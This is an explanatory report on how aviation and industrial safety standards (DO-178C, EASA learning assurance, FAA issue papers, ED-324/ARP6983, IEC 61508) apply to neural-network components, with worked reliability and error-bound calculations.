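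Cima and colleagues describe a network trained to detect aircraft that identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included a type of helicopter whose rotor rests on a roughly cone-shaped part, which probably explains the mistake. In ordinary code, a reviewer could find and delete a rule that treats cone shapes as helicopters, but the network's weights that cause the mistake may also help it recognise real helicopters.

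*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a presentation from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, sorts such risks by whether the input lies between the training examples, very close to one of them, or near the edge of the operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is the stated range of conditions for the network's use. An edge case for the taxi brake might be a low sun shining into the camera just as a dog crosses the taxiway.

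Even an input very close to a training example can produce a wrong answer. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, in order to change the network's output. A little arithmetic shows how this is possible. The runway-sign network takes colour images of 128 × 128 pixels, which contain 49,152 numbers. Imagine a node connected to all of them by weights of either +0.1 or −0.1. On a scale from 0 to 1, one brightness step of an ordinary camera is about 0.004. If an attacker raises every number that has a positive weight by one step and lowers every number that has a negative weight, the node's sum rises by

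49,152 × 0.1 × 0.004 ≈ 20

Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and typically changes the sum by only about 0.09. A network can therefore pass many tests with noisy images and still fail on a carefully chosen change that is no larger. This matters to aircraft designers even if they don't expect anyone to tamper with the camera image, because it shows that a correct answer on one image is weak evidence about all the images close to it.

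Redman and colleagues compare pruning, a common technique, to the removal of dead code. Developers delete the weights that contribute least to the output, and can sometimes remove more than 90% of a network with little effect on its performance. The comparison is imperfect because a weight that seldom matters may help to recognise a rare obstacle, and the shortcut from cones to helicopters could survive pruning because it often gives the right answer.

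### What proof can add

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that no tester will try, and DO-178C's formal methods supplement already allows proof in place of some tests. The best-known example for neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design looked up the best manoeuvre in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden nodes, takes five numbers, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

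In 2017 Katz and colleagues used an automated solver to check properties of these networks. They proved that one network advises a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The engineers defined "near" and "from the left" as ranges of numbers, and the result holds for every combination of values in those ranges.

The method relies on the simplicity of the hidden nodes, each of which passes on its sum or, if the sum is negative, outputs zero. Once the solver has fixed that choice for every node, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, so the solver has to rule out huge groups of them at once. The problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

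Levy and Perl (2026) put the limit for formal methods at a few thousand neurons. This is reasonable for exact solvers of the kind that Katz and colleagues used, but too low for formal methods as a whole. Tools such as α,β-CROWN, which Cofer recommends, compute guaranteed bounds on the output and split the problem into smaller pieces where the bounds are too loose. α,β-CROWN's developers report that it can handle image networks with millions of weights. Proofs at that size usually establish local robustness around one particular image.

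The same tools can find faults. Cofer reports that a team used one of them, Marabou, to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The team confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found that it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which was unintended.

Proof is harder for larger networks, and it also requires engineers to write down the property they want to prove. They can do this for collision avoidance, where the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, but no one knows how to specify in terms of pixels that a network must brake for every obstacle. Cofer therefore suggested that simple networks with a few numerical inputs might be suitable up to Level A, if developers used proof or extremely dense testing to rule out unintended behaviour. The suggestion did not cover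 networks that process images.

### Is nondeterminism the obstacle?

Many accounts instead say that neural networks do not fit DO-178C because they are not deterministic. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls learning-based algorithms "fundamentally stochastic" and classical ones essentially deterministic. Zietsman writes that DO-178C's traceability assumes the same input will always give the same output, and that a trained network does not satisfy this assumption.

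Training usually involves chance, since it starts from random weights and shuffles the examples. But it ends before the aircraft flies, and nothing in the C routine above is random. A frozen network of any size can repeat its outputs exactly if the additions always happen in the same order. Cima and colleagues describe a network's operations as a mathematically unambiguous function, but warn that the network's behaviour can change when engineers move it to different hardware or software.

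Zietsman's example of nondeterminism is a model that picks among possible outputs at random, as chatbots often do when choosing the next word. An obstacle detector has no such step. Redman and colleagues doubted claims of repeatability because people may not fully understand a network's internal states, but engineers can compare two outputs bit by bit without that understanding.

Determinism also commonly refers to timing. *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (2024) points out that certified hardware for running networks needs a predictable execution time. This can be hard to achieve on complex processors, but conventional avionics software has the same problem.

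Trained networks are weak in the third sense, predictability on new inputs. But conventional programs, such as the drone's steering rule, can have the same weakness and still comply with DO-178C.

The remaining sense, that the behaviour follows from written requirements, explains the gaps in the table. Making a network repeatable to the last bit, within a fixed time, would not change any "not met" entry. Conversely, a handwritten radio program may wait for a random time before it resends a message. Its behaviour is not repeatable, but a reviewer can trace the wait to a requirement and check that the code implements it. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) also attributes the breakdown to engineers being unable to trace requirements down to explicit lines of code. Zietsman makes both this argument and the one about repeatability, but this one is stronger.

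### Why Level D is different

Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, source code verification or structural coverage. Developers treat the software largely as a black box and test it against high-level requirements. Most of the obstacles in the table therefore do not apply, and Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network can satisfy every applicable objective. They assume that the weights are frozen, that training precedes software development and that the high-level requirements are in ordinary written form.

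Their conclusion also depends on how developers classify the weights. The objective for parameter data applies at Level D, and the weights would fail it if the team called them parameter data. The same weights pass if the team calls the trained model a set of low-level requirements, because the objective then doesn't apply. The model-based supplement to DO-178C gives some support for this choice, since it lets programmers write code directly from a model. The network is no easier to understand at Level D, and the obstacles disappear only because the standard requires less there.

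Demanding less is reasonable when a failure would have minor consequences, as when the runway-sign reader only informs the pilot, who can still look out of the window. Dmitriev and colleagues tested that system on a mixture of synthetic and real images and measured an average precision above 99%. Their trial shows that a team can produce the evidence for Level D, but it is weak evidence about performance at a real airport. The synthetic images came from only four simulated airports, with training and test images drawn at random from the same collection, and there were only about 50 real images. A detector that fails on one image in 20 would still have about a 1 in 13 chance of getting all 50 right. Dmitriev and colleagues describe the real-image testing as a demonstration of the concept.

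The FAA has since agreed on a way to show compliance for a real Level D network, which recommends cruising altitudes to pilots.

At Level C, the objectives for low-level requirements and statement coverage apply again. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) analysed 23 objectives for the sign reader at that level. The system met 14 of them directly, but five others depended on safeguards in the surrounding system. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional assurance up to Level C, and only for selected applications.

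## What are aviation regulators asking for instead?

Aviation regulators want developers to provide evidence about the data, the training and the performance of the finished model in place of the missing chain of requirements. EASA has organized this evidence into a full development process called learning assurance. The FAA puts more weight on measurable properties of the finished model and settles the details project by project. Both are starting with functions whose failure would be less severe than hazardous.

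EASA has so far only proposed general rules for machine learning, but it can already apply its approach to individual projects. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, an extra requirement for a design feature that existing rules do not adequately cover. EASA wrote it after receiving a proposal to build a deep neural network into an aircraft system. The special condition requires the applicant to show compliance with every applicable objective in EASA's concept paper, which is otherwise only guidance.

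### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right arm runs up through tests of larger and larger parts of the system. EASA's version is a W, because developers design and verify a learned component twice. They train a model, usually on powerful computers on the ground, and verify it there. Then they convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again. DO-178C still applies to the code that runs the model.

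| Step | What developers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and ODD | State what the component must do, and in which conditions | Reviewed requirements, and a list of operating conditions with their ranges |
| Data management | Collect, label, clean and divide the data | Records of where the data came from, and checks of labels, coverage and independence |
| Training | Choose a type of model and train it | Descriptions of the model, the training settings and the computers and software used |
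| Model verification | Test the trained model on data kept out of training | Measured performance, a bound on the error for new data, and robustness results |
| Implementation | Convert the model for the aircraft's computer | A record of each conversion and its effect, plus the usual evidence for the code |
| Verification on the target | Test the converted model on that computer, then in the whole system | Performance in the target environment, and tests against the requirements |

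EASA defines learning assurance as planned actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The machine-learning component must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, work on new data (generalisation) and tolerate disturbances to its inputs (robustness). The definition doesn't require an explanation of individual weights.

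According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA prefers developers to rely as little as possible on the training environment. Developers who want credit for claiming that their training method reliably produces safe models should qualify the training tools. Otherwise, most of the case is based on the frozen model, and developers must show that converting it for the aircraft has not degraded its behaviour.

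### What the operational design domain does

EASA distinguishes between the operational domain of a whole system and the operational design domain (ODD) of the ML component inside it. For example, an airline might want a system that uses a camera on the airliner's nose to warn the pilots about obstacles on the taxiway, by day and night in any weather. If the network works badly in heavy snow, the developers can leave snow out of the ODD, but the rest of the system must then deal with snow in some other way, for instance by telling the pilots that the warnings are off.

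The ODD also includes conditions that matter only to the component, such as image contrast or blur from vibration. One range may depend on another. For example, the ODD might include darker scenes only when the taxi lights are on. In exceptional cases, the ODD can be wider than the operational domain, because training on a wider range of a condition sometimes improves the model.

This list of conditions affects most of the later evidence. The team uses it to decide which images to collect, and reviewers can compare the dataset with it. It also defines which inputs count as unfamiliar, and EASA wants explicit requirements for detecting them. Specialists in the aircraft system and in machine learning review the ranges.

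Developers may discover further requirements as they work, for example that an obstacle must be at least 20 pixels high. EASA wants them to send these derived requirements to the safety engineers, as DO-178C already requires, but this still doesn't cover the choices implicit in the model's weights.

EASA sets these objectives but does not prescribe methods for meeting them. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) proposed a method in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. Developers fill in tables with the range and distribution of each condition. They tried it on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks and produced a more detailed ODD than earlier ones for the same task. The trial provides less evidence that the method would work for camera-based systems, because distances, speeds and angles have natural ranges, while a category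 such as "obstacle" has no minimum or maximum.

### Is the dataset complete?

Even a well-defined ODD is hard to cover with data. Suppose the taxiway camera's ODD has ten conditions, such as brightness, rain and distance, and the team divides each into five bands. There are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations, so a million images would leave at least 89% of them without an image. The team could settle for covering every pair of bands from different conditions, of which there are only 1,125, but it would need a reason to believe that three or more conditions never combine to cause a failure.

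EASA commissioned a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways of meeting the agency's harder objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. They worked on three applications: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system.

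*MLEAP*, the project's 2024 summary (Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues), identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. None of the tools the project tested could isolate even a few of these factors. The tools helped to structure an assessment, but experts still had to interpret the results. Better tools will not remove all of the difficulty, because measuring completeness objectively requires knowing everything the system could encounter.

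Completeness also conflicts with representativeness. If a dog appears in one taxiway image in 10,000, a representative set of 100,000 images contains about ten dogs, which is too few for a network to learn from. The team can add 5,000 pictures of dogs, but the set then overstates how often dogs appear, and the average score on a test set built this way will not predict the average score in service. Belkacem and colleagues suggest using the ODD to decide how far to favour rare cases, and asking developers to justify the balance they choose.

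EASA wants three separate datasets. Developers use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to compare candidate models, and the test set to judge the final one. For less critical functions, EASA may accept some overlap between the test set and the other two. Any overlap tends to inflate the test results, because the model was trained or selected using some of the same data.

### Bounds on the error for new data

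A model that does well on its training examples may do worse on new ones, and the difference is the generalisation gap. One of EASA's objectives calls for a quantified bound on it. A simple textbook bound shows what this involves and why it is difficult. Suppose that training chooses one model from a finite number M of possible models, using n independent examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

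error on new data ≤ error on training data + √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

The second term grows with M because a method with more models to choose from is more likely to find one that fits the examples by luck. It shrinks as n grows because a model is less likely to fit many examples by luck.

A network with 1,000 weights, each stored in 8 bits, has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln M is about 5,545. With a million examples and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 0.053. If the network gets 1% of its training examples wrong, it will get at most about 6.3% of new ones wrong. For a network with 100 million weights, the second term is about 16.7. The upper bound on the error rate is then about 1,670%, which every network satisfies.

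Belkacem and colleagues tried several published bounds on the project's aviation applications and found a similar divide. The bounds could be precise for networks of moderate size but were inconclusive for deep ones. Some published measures based on the size of the weights even tend to predict the opposite of what happens. EASA's objective is therefore hardest to meet for image networks, where conventional software offers the fewest alternatives.

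Developers can measure the error on a separate test set instead of counting possible models. Both methods assume that the examples are independent and were taken under the same conditions as the images in service. Neighbouring frames from a taxi run are nearly identical, so a million frames from a hundred runs are not a million independent examples.

The project recommends combining several kinds of evidence, including statistical tests, simulation and an analysis of the errors themselves. The damage-detection application had a target accuracy of 95%, but that figure does not show whether the missed 5% consisted of shallow dents or lightning strikes, which an airline would want to know. The project also found that most robustness properties can still be proved only around individual inputs, except for networks with few inputs.

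### EASA's AI levels and proposed rules

EASA classifies applications into numbered AI Levels by how much authority the system has. These are separate from the design assurance levels A to E. AI Level 0 covers systems that process information without any link to a decision. At AI Level 1, the system informs or advises, and a person decides and acts, as with the taxiway warning. At AI Level 2, the system may also choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time, as with an automatic taxi brake. At AI Level 3, the system has full authority, with a person monitoring it remotely or with no person involved.

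A system with a low AI Level can still be critical, because advice can be dangerous if pilots have no time to check it. EASA therefore sets a second limit, based on the design assurance level. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA says it will initially accept no ML component containing Level A or B items. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, it will accept only Level D. It also bars developers from lowering the assurance level of items inside an ML component.

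EASA is now turning the concept paper into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with general specifications for AI Levels 1 and 2. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and EASA says it responds to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for this work list the regulations on pilots, air traffic controllers and aerodromes, among others.

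Comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had yet to publish its responses or the second proposal.

On 3 June 2026 EASA published a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, which adds AI Level 3, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and knowledge). EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August and described Issue 3 as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. In September the agency still called it a proposed issue.

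The US industry body AIA objects to parts of this approach. It wants regulators to judge machine learning by its role in the system rather than regulate the model itself, and to require no more safety than they would from a conventional system with the same risk. It also considers bias and discrimination to be outside an aviation safety regulator's remit, which would rule out some of EASA's ethics requirements.

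The same level of safety can require different evidence, though. A developer who cannot trace 100 million weights to requirements has to offer something else, and EASA (2026) says it is focusing on this additional evidence while keeping its safety expectations unchanged. AIA's point is stronger against excluding Levels A and B, since a conventional system with the same risk would at least be eligible for approval.

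### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

The special condition and the concept paper both come from EASA, but manufacturers would prefer a standard that both EASA and the FAA accept, as they do DO-178C. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE has been working on one since 2019, which EUROCAE will publish as ED-324 and SAE as ARP6983. The standard follows EASA's ideas closely. It includes the W-shaped process and learning assurance, and it treats a model and its data processing as a single component.

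SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, sets out the scope of the standard's first edition. It covers only frozen models from offline supervised learning, and only airborne functions that the safety analysis assigns to Level C or below. The limit for aircraft matches EASA's. For ground-based air traffic control systems, which have their own scales, the draft goes one grade higher than EASA would initially accept. The first edition excludes information security and human factors.

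The presentation describes a deployed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or neither. Like conventional software, a qualified model may still have known defects on record. The presentation also says that safety in machine learning means meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. These statements are compatible only if "correct" means that the model meets its requirements and those requirements allow some wrong answers. For example, if the taxiway camera must detect 99% of obstacles, a network that misses one in 100 is still correct.

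The safety engineers still have to account for those misses. Suppose an aircraft meets an obstacle once in 100 flight hours and a missed obstacle counts as a major failure condition. The qualified network will miss one obstacle in 10,000 hours on average, or 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is ten times the limit of about 10⁻⁵. If the engineers assumed that a qualified network never fails, they would leave the largest contribution to the risk out of their calculation. They need either a much stricter threshold or something else that catches most of the misses.

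The standard has taken longer than planned. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports covering worked examples and reinforcement learning are due in June 2027, so the first users may have to apply the standard without the examples.

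### The FAA's approach

The FAA began with applications instead of a general framework. It held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and published its roadmap in 2024. In the roadmap, the FAA tells applicants to use existing methods except where they are clearly inadequate, and to begin with simple, less critical functions. When a project raises a new question, the FAA and the applicant record it and the agreed answer in an issue paper.

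In its meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to write requirements based on them and to show that the deployed system meets those requirements. The table gives hypothetical examples of such requirements for software that recommends a cruising altitude.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the development data | 99% of recommendations are within 1,000 feet of the reference answer |
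| Behaviour | What the model does inside its ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | The system gives no recommendation if the aircraft's weight is outside the ODD |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | The average error on new flights is below 300 feet |
| Level of confidence | A statistical measure of how good the output is | The limit on average error holds with 95% confidence |
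| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | A change of 1 °C moves the recommendation by no more than 1,000 feet |
| Data completeness | How well the data cover the valid inputs | The data include every combination of weight and temperature bands |

A tester can check requirements like these without knowing how the developers trained the model. But a model can meet them and still behave dangerously. One recommendation in 1,000 that is wrong by 10,000 feet adds only 10 feet to the average error. The definition of unintended behaviour also covers only inputs outside the ODD. When the aircraft detector described by Cima and colleagues mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter, it may have been working within its ODD, in which case the mistake would count as ordinary error. Applicants would need separate limits on severe errors to catch such cases.

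### The Collins cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace has taken a real product through the issue paper process. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests efficient altitudes to pilots, using a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is Level D because it only gives advice and the pilot makes the decision, which is why Collins and the FAA chose it as a trial.

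Collins first sent the FAA a paper describing the network and its ODD, the training data and method, and test results for accuracy and reliability. They then agreed on how this evidence could show compliance with the regulations. The FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, which applies to several technical standard orders (minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment). Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the network's assurance requirements were not reduced even though it was only part of a larger system. One of them, Cofer, works for Collins, so this is partly the applicant's own account.

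The agreement is a useful but limited precedent. It covers the means of showing compliance and does not approve a finished product. Level D also excludes most of the objectives that a network cannot meet. And because the network replaces an existing algorithm, engineers can use that algorithm to calculate the right answer for any input, which no algorithm can do for the taxiway camera.

The FAA has also studied a harder case, a camera-based landing aid for small aircraft. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* describes the aid, which is intended as a backup to navigation systems such as GPS. In flight tests it recognised both runways that were in its training data and runways that were not. The project was research and not an approval, but one of its aims was to assess the W-shaped process, so the FAA has some direct experience of EASA's method.

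Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals in Europe by the end of 2025. In an account of its work for a September 2026 conference, EASA describes guidance, research and proposed rules but does not mention an approved product.

### Evidence about the process or about the model

The FAA's main concern about ED-324 is that it focuses on how developers build a model instead of on the model they deploy. This concern is reasonable because a careful team can follow every step and still produce a network with a dangerous gap. Retraining from another random starting point would leave the process evidence almost unchanged, but the new network might make different mistakes. Testing the deployed model provides evidence about the specific network that will fly.

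The FAA accepts DO-178C, which also relies heavily on process, but it lets reviewers check each step against the one before. Training has no such intermediate steps. DO-178C also has decades of service experience behind it, while EASA cites limited experience as its reason for excluding the highest levels.

EASA asks for process evidence on the grounds that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it. This argument is most convincing for the test data. Suppose a team reports that the taxiway camera detected 99.5% of obstacles in 20,000 test images. The figure means little if the developers also trained on those images, if the labels are wrong or if every image comes from the same sunny airport. Nobody can find these faults by examining the model, because they show up only in records of how the team collected, labelled and separated the data.

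Records of the training itself, such as the number of passes through the dataset, are less informative. They help engineers reproduce a model or investigate a fault, but they are weak evidence of whether the model will recognise a towbar lying on the ground. A sensible standard would therefore set strict requirements for the ODD, the test data and the deployed model's measured performance, and looser ones for the choice of training method. EASA already prefers to rely little on the training environment, which is consistent with this approach.

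In practice, the two authorities are closer than their dispute suggests. The draft standard includes performance thresholds, and the evidence Collins gave the FAA included a description of its data and training. The authorities still have to agree on ED-324, and EASA worries that it may arrive too late to support the agency's new rules. If only one authority adopts the standard, manufacturers may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same network, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the cost could keep the technology out of aircraft.

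## How does IEC 61508 allocate failure probability, and does the allocation cover software?

IEC 61508 limits the failure probability of each complete safety function, and engineers divide that limit among the parts of the system. The standard accepts probabilistic components such as sensors and valves, but it assigns no failure probability to software. Contrary to a common summary of the standard, a known error rate therefore does not make a neural network fit IEC 61508 better than DO-178C.

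The standard covers a safety system from the first concept through hazard analysis, design, installation, operation and modification to decommissioning. The early phases set the target failure probabilities. IEC (2004), in a basic guide to the standard, gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The hazard analysis determines that when someone lifts the cover by 5 millimetres, the motor must lose power and the blade must stop within a second. The risk assessment determines how reliably this must happen, which depends on whether the blade would bruise a hand or cut it off, and on whether workers lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. In this example, the function needs SIL 2.

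### From tolerable risk to required risk reduction

Suppose a chemical plant has a pressure vessel, and about once every ten years a control fault drives the pressure dangerously high. Each such event is a demand, a situation in which the protection has to act. The company has decided it can tolerate one burst in 100,000 years, or 10⁻⁵ per year. The vessel already has a spring-loaded relief valve, which fails to open on 2% of demands.

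With only the relief valve, the vessel would burst 0.1 × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻³ times a year, or once in 500 years. That is 200 times the tolerable rate. The company therefore adds an electronic shutdown function, which measures the pressure and closes the feed pipe if it is too high. The largest share of demands on which this function may fail is

10⁻⁵ / (2 × 10⁻³) = 5 × 10⁻³

or 1 in 200. The standard calls this step allocation, because engineers allocate the necessary risk reduction to different means of protection. The relief valve gets credit even though it is purely mechanical.

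The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the control fault occurred every year, the shutdown function would have to fail on no more than 1 demand in 2,000. The multiplication also assumes that the two protections fail independently. If a sticky residue can block both the relief valve and the pipe to the pressure sensor, the true risk is higher than the calculated risk.

IEC 61508 does not supply the figure of 10⁻⁵ or require this method. Engineers can also use qualitative methods, such as a chart that gives a SIL based on the severity of the injury and the frequency of exposure. The tolerable risk comes from law, regulators and company policy. In Britain, according to Ladkin (2008), the Health and Safety Executive uses the standard to judge whether a safety-critical system has reduced risk "as low as reasonably practicable", as English law requires.

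### Failure on demand and failure per hour

The limits apply to dangerous failures, which stop the safety function from working when it is needed. If the shutdown function closes the feed pipe for no reason, the plant loses production but the vessel does not burst, so engineers count this as a safe failure.

The standard measures dangerous failures in two ways. The average probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD) is for functions that have to act no more than once a year, which the standard calls low demand. The average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) is for functions that act more often or work continuously. PR electronics, an instrument maker, lists the ranges for both:

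| SIL | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The columns match because a year has roughly 10⁴ hours. A function that faces one demand a year and fails on 1 in 100 demands fails dangerously about once a century, or about 10⁻⁶ times an hour. Both the 1 in 100 probability and the hourly rate lie on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

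The shutdown function's limit of 5 × 10⁻³ is in the SIL 2 range, but SIL 2 alone is a looser requirement. A function that fails on 9 demands in 1,000 also meets SIL 2, but the vessel would then burst 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, almost twice the tolerable rate. Engineers who have calculated a limit should keep it in the specification next to the SIL.

The table stops at 10⁻⁵ on demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour because the standard does not allow claims of lower figures for a single electronic system. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition's software part, describes these limits as what relatively complex systems can currently achieve. A plant that needs more risk reduction has to add a separate protection or make the process less dangerous.

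The factory tug is a high-demand case. Suppose its braking function needs SIL 2 and it meets an obstacle ten times an hour. The SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour allows it to miss one obstacle in 10 million. A network that misses one in 100 would fail once every ten hours, 100,000 times the limit.

### Splitting the budget

The shutdown function works only if the sensor, the logic and the shut-off valve all work. When each part's probability of failure is small, the chance that at least one fails is very close to the sum of those probabilities. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)*, a page from a product manual, gives the same rule for hourly figures: engineers add the values along the chain, and the total must not exceed the limit for the SIL.

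A rule of thumb in the process industry allocates 35% of the failure probability budget to the sensor, 15% to the logic and 50% to the actuator, the part that physically acts.

| Part | Share | Allowed probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor | 35% | 1.75 × 10⁻³ |
| Logic | 15% | 0.75 × 10⁻³ |
| Shut-off valve | 50% | 2.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Whole function | 100% | 5 × 10⁻³ |

The valve gets the largest share because a mechanical part that stands still for years can stick. These shares are a starting point. The standard limits the total, so a team with a very reliable valve can allocate some of the valve's share to a cheaper sensor.

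To check the valve, engineers need the rate λ at which it develops dangerous faults that nobody notices, and the time T between the tests that would reveal them. If technicians repair every fault they find, the chance that the valve is already stuck t hours after a test is about λt. The average of this from one test to the next is

PFD ≈ λT / 2

If λ is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and technicians test the valve once a year (8,760 hours), the result is about 2.2 × 10⁻³, just within the valve's share. Testing every two years would double it to 4.4 × 10⁻³, which exceeds that share. The formula assumes each test finds every fault. Real tests miss some, so engineers include the test's coverage in more careful calculations.

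### What the calculation leaves out

Now suppose the plant has an old dial gauge instead of an electronic pressure sensor. A camera films the dial, and a trained network reads the needle's position. The camera's electronics develop hidden faults at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, so with yearly tests the formula gives 4.4 × 10⁻³, well over the sensor's share of 1.75 × 10⁻³.

The usual remedy is to add a second camera and let either one trigger the shutdown. The chance that both have failed independently, averaged over the year, is (λT)²/3, or about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. Some causes, such as overheating, can disable both cameras. If a tenth of faults have such causes, they add about 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. The total is about 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is nearly ten times lower than with one camera and well within the share.

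But suppose the network misreads the needle whenever condensation forms on the gauge's glass. Both cameras point at the same glass and run the same network, so both readings will be wrong at the same time. The second camera reduces the calculated probability almost tenfold but does not reduce this danger, and neither would more frequent tests. The formula describes parts that start out working, break at some point and work again after a repair, whereas the network has had its fault since installation and will still have it after every test unless someone changes the design.

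This omission is deliberate. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity* (2025) reproduces IEC's explanation that conventional reliability analysis is not widely agreed to apply to systematic failures. Engineers usually have to judge the measures against such failures qualitatively.

The standard's guidelines make the same division. In Part 6 (IEC, 2010), one annex covers calculating the probability of hardware failure, another covers hardware faults with a common cause, and a third shows how to apply tables of software development techniques. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, confirms that the standard deliberately omits probabilities of systematic failure, for both hardware and software, because the subject is controversial.

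The target covers software as well as hardware. The company wants no more than one burst in 100,000 years, whether the cause is a stuck valve or a programming error. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 allows a developer who has met all the standard's requirements to claim that the function achieves its target. If the company calculates a failure probability of 4.5 × 10⁻³ for the hardware and the software team follows the required process, the company may claim 5 × 10⁻³ for the whole function, although nobody has estimated how often the software fails.

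According to the draft, the requirements on systematic faults draw on experience and judgement from industry. That experience comes largely from programs like a conventional shutdown program of a few thousand lines. It is a reasonable basis for trusting such a program, but a much weaker one for trusting a neural network that reads a dial.

### Systematic capability and the routes to it

IEC 61508 gives software a systematic capability (SC), graded from SC 1 to SC 4, instead of a failure probability. The grade expresses confidence that an element's developers have avoided or controlled design faults well enough for a safety function of the corresponding SIL. Ladkin calls it "a non-numerical quality". According to Omron, software has no SIL of its own, and "SIL 3 software" is shorthand for software whose developers used techniques good enough for a particular SIL 3 function.

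A SIL 2 claim must meet three requirements. The calculated probability of hardware failure must be low enough, the hardware must have the minimum redundancy that the standard prescribes, and every element must normally have a systematic capability of at least SC 2. If the dial-reading software only has SC 1, it normally limits the whole shutdown function to SIL 1, even if the plant installs more cameras.

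The 2010 edition gives software three routes to a systematic capability. The first is to develop it according to the standard. Annexes list techniques for each stage of the work and grade them by SIL. These are some of the entries:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing safety requirements forward to the software architecture | R | R | HR | HR |
| Tests that run every statement | R | HR | HR | HR |
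| Tests that take every branch | R | R | HR | HR |
| Tests that achieve MC/DC | R | R | R | HR |
| Artificial intelligence for fault correction | – | NR | NR | NR |

HR means highly recommended, R means recommended and NR means positively not recommended. A dash means that the standard makes no recommendation for or against the technique. A team that leaves out a highly recommended technique, or uses one that is positively not recommended, has to explain why and get the assessor's agreement.

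The entry on artificial intelligence concerns software that uses AI to respond to faults while the system is running, for example by working out what has gone wrong and adjusting the controls. A network that reads a dial does something different. The entry is also weaker than a ban, although people sometimes read it as banning machine learning above SIL 1. It dates from before deep learning came into wide use, so it is poor evidence of what the committee would have written about image networks.

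Deleting the entry on artificial intelligence would do little to help a network comply, because the other rows are a greater obstacle. They assume that people can follow the software's design. A network can reach full code coverage with one or two tests, as the taxi-brake example showed, and nobody can trace its weights to requirements. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, concludes that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software whose internal structure people cannot analyse. He makes an exception for symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules that engineers can mostly verify in the usual ways.

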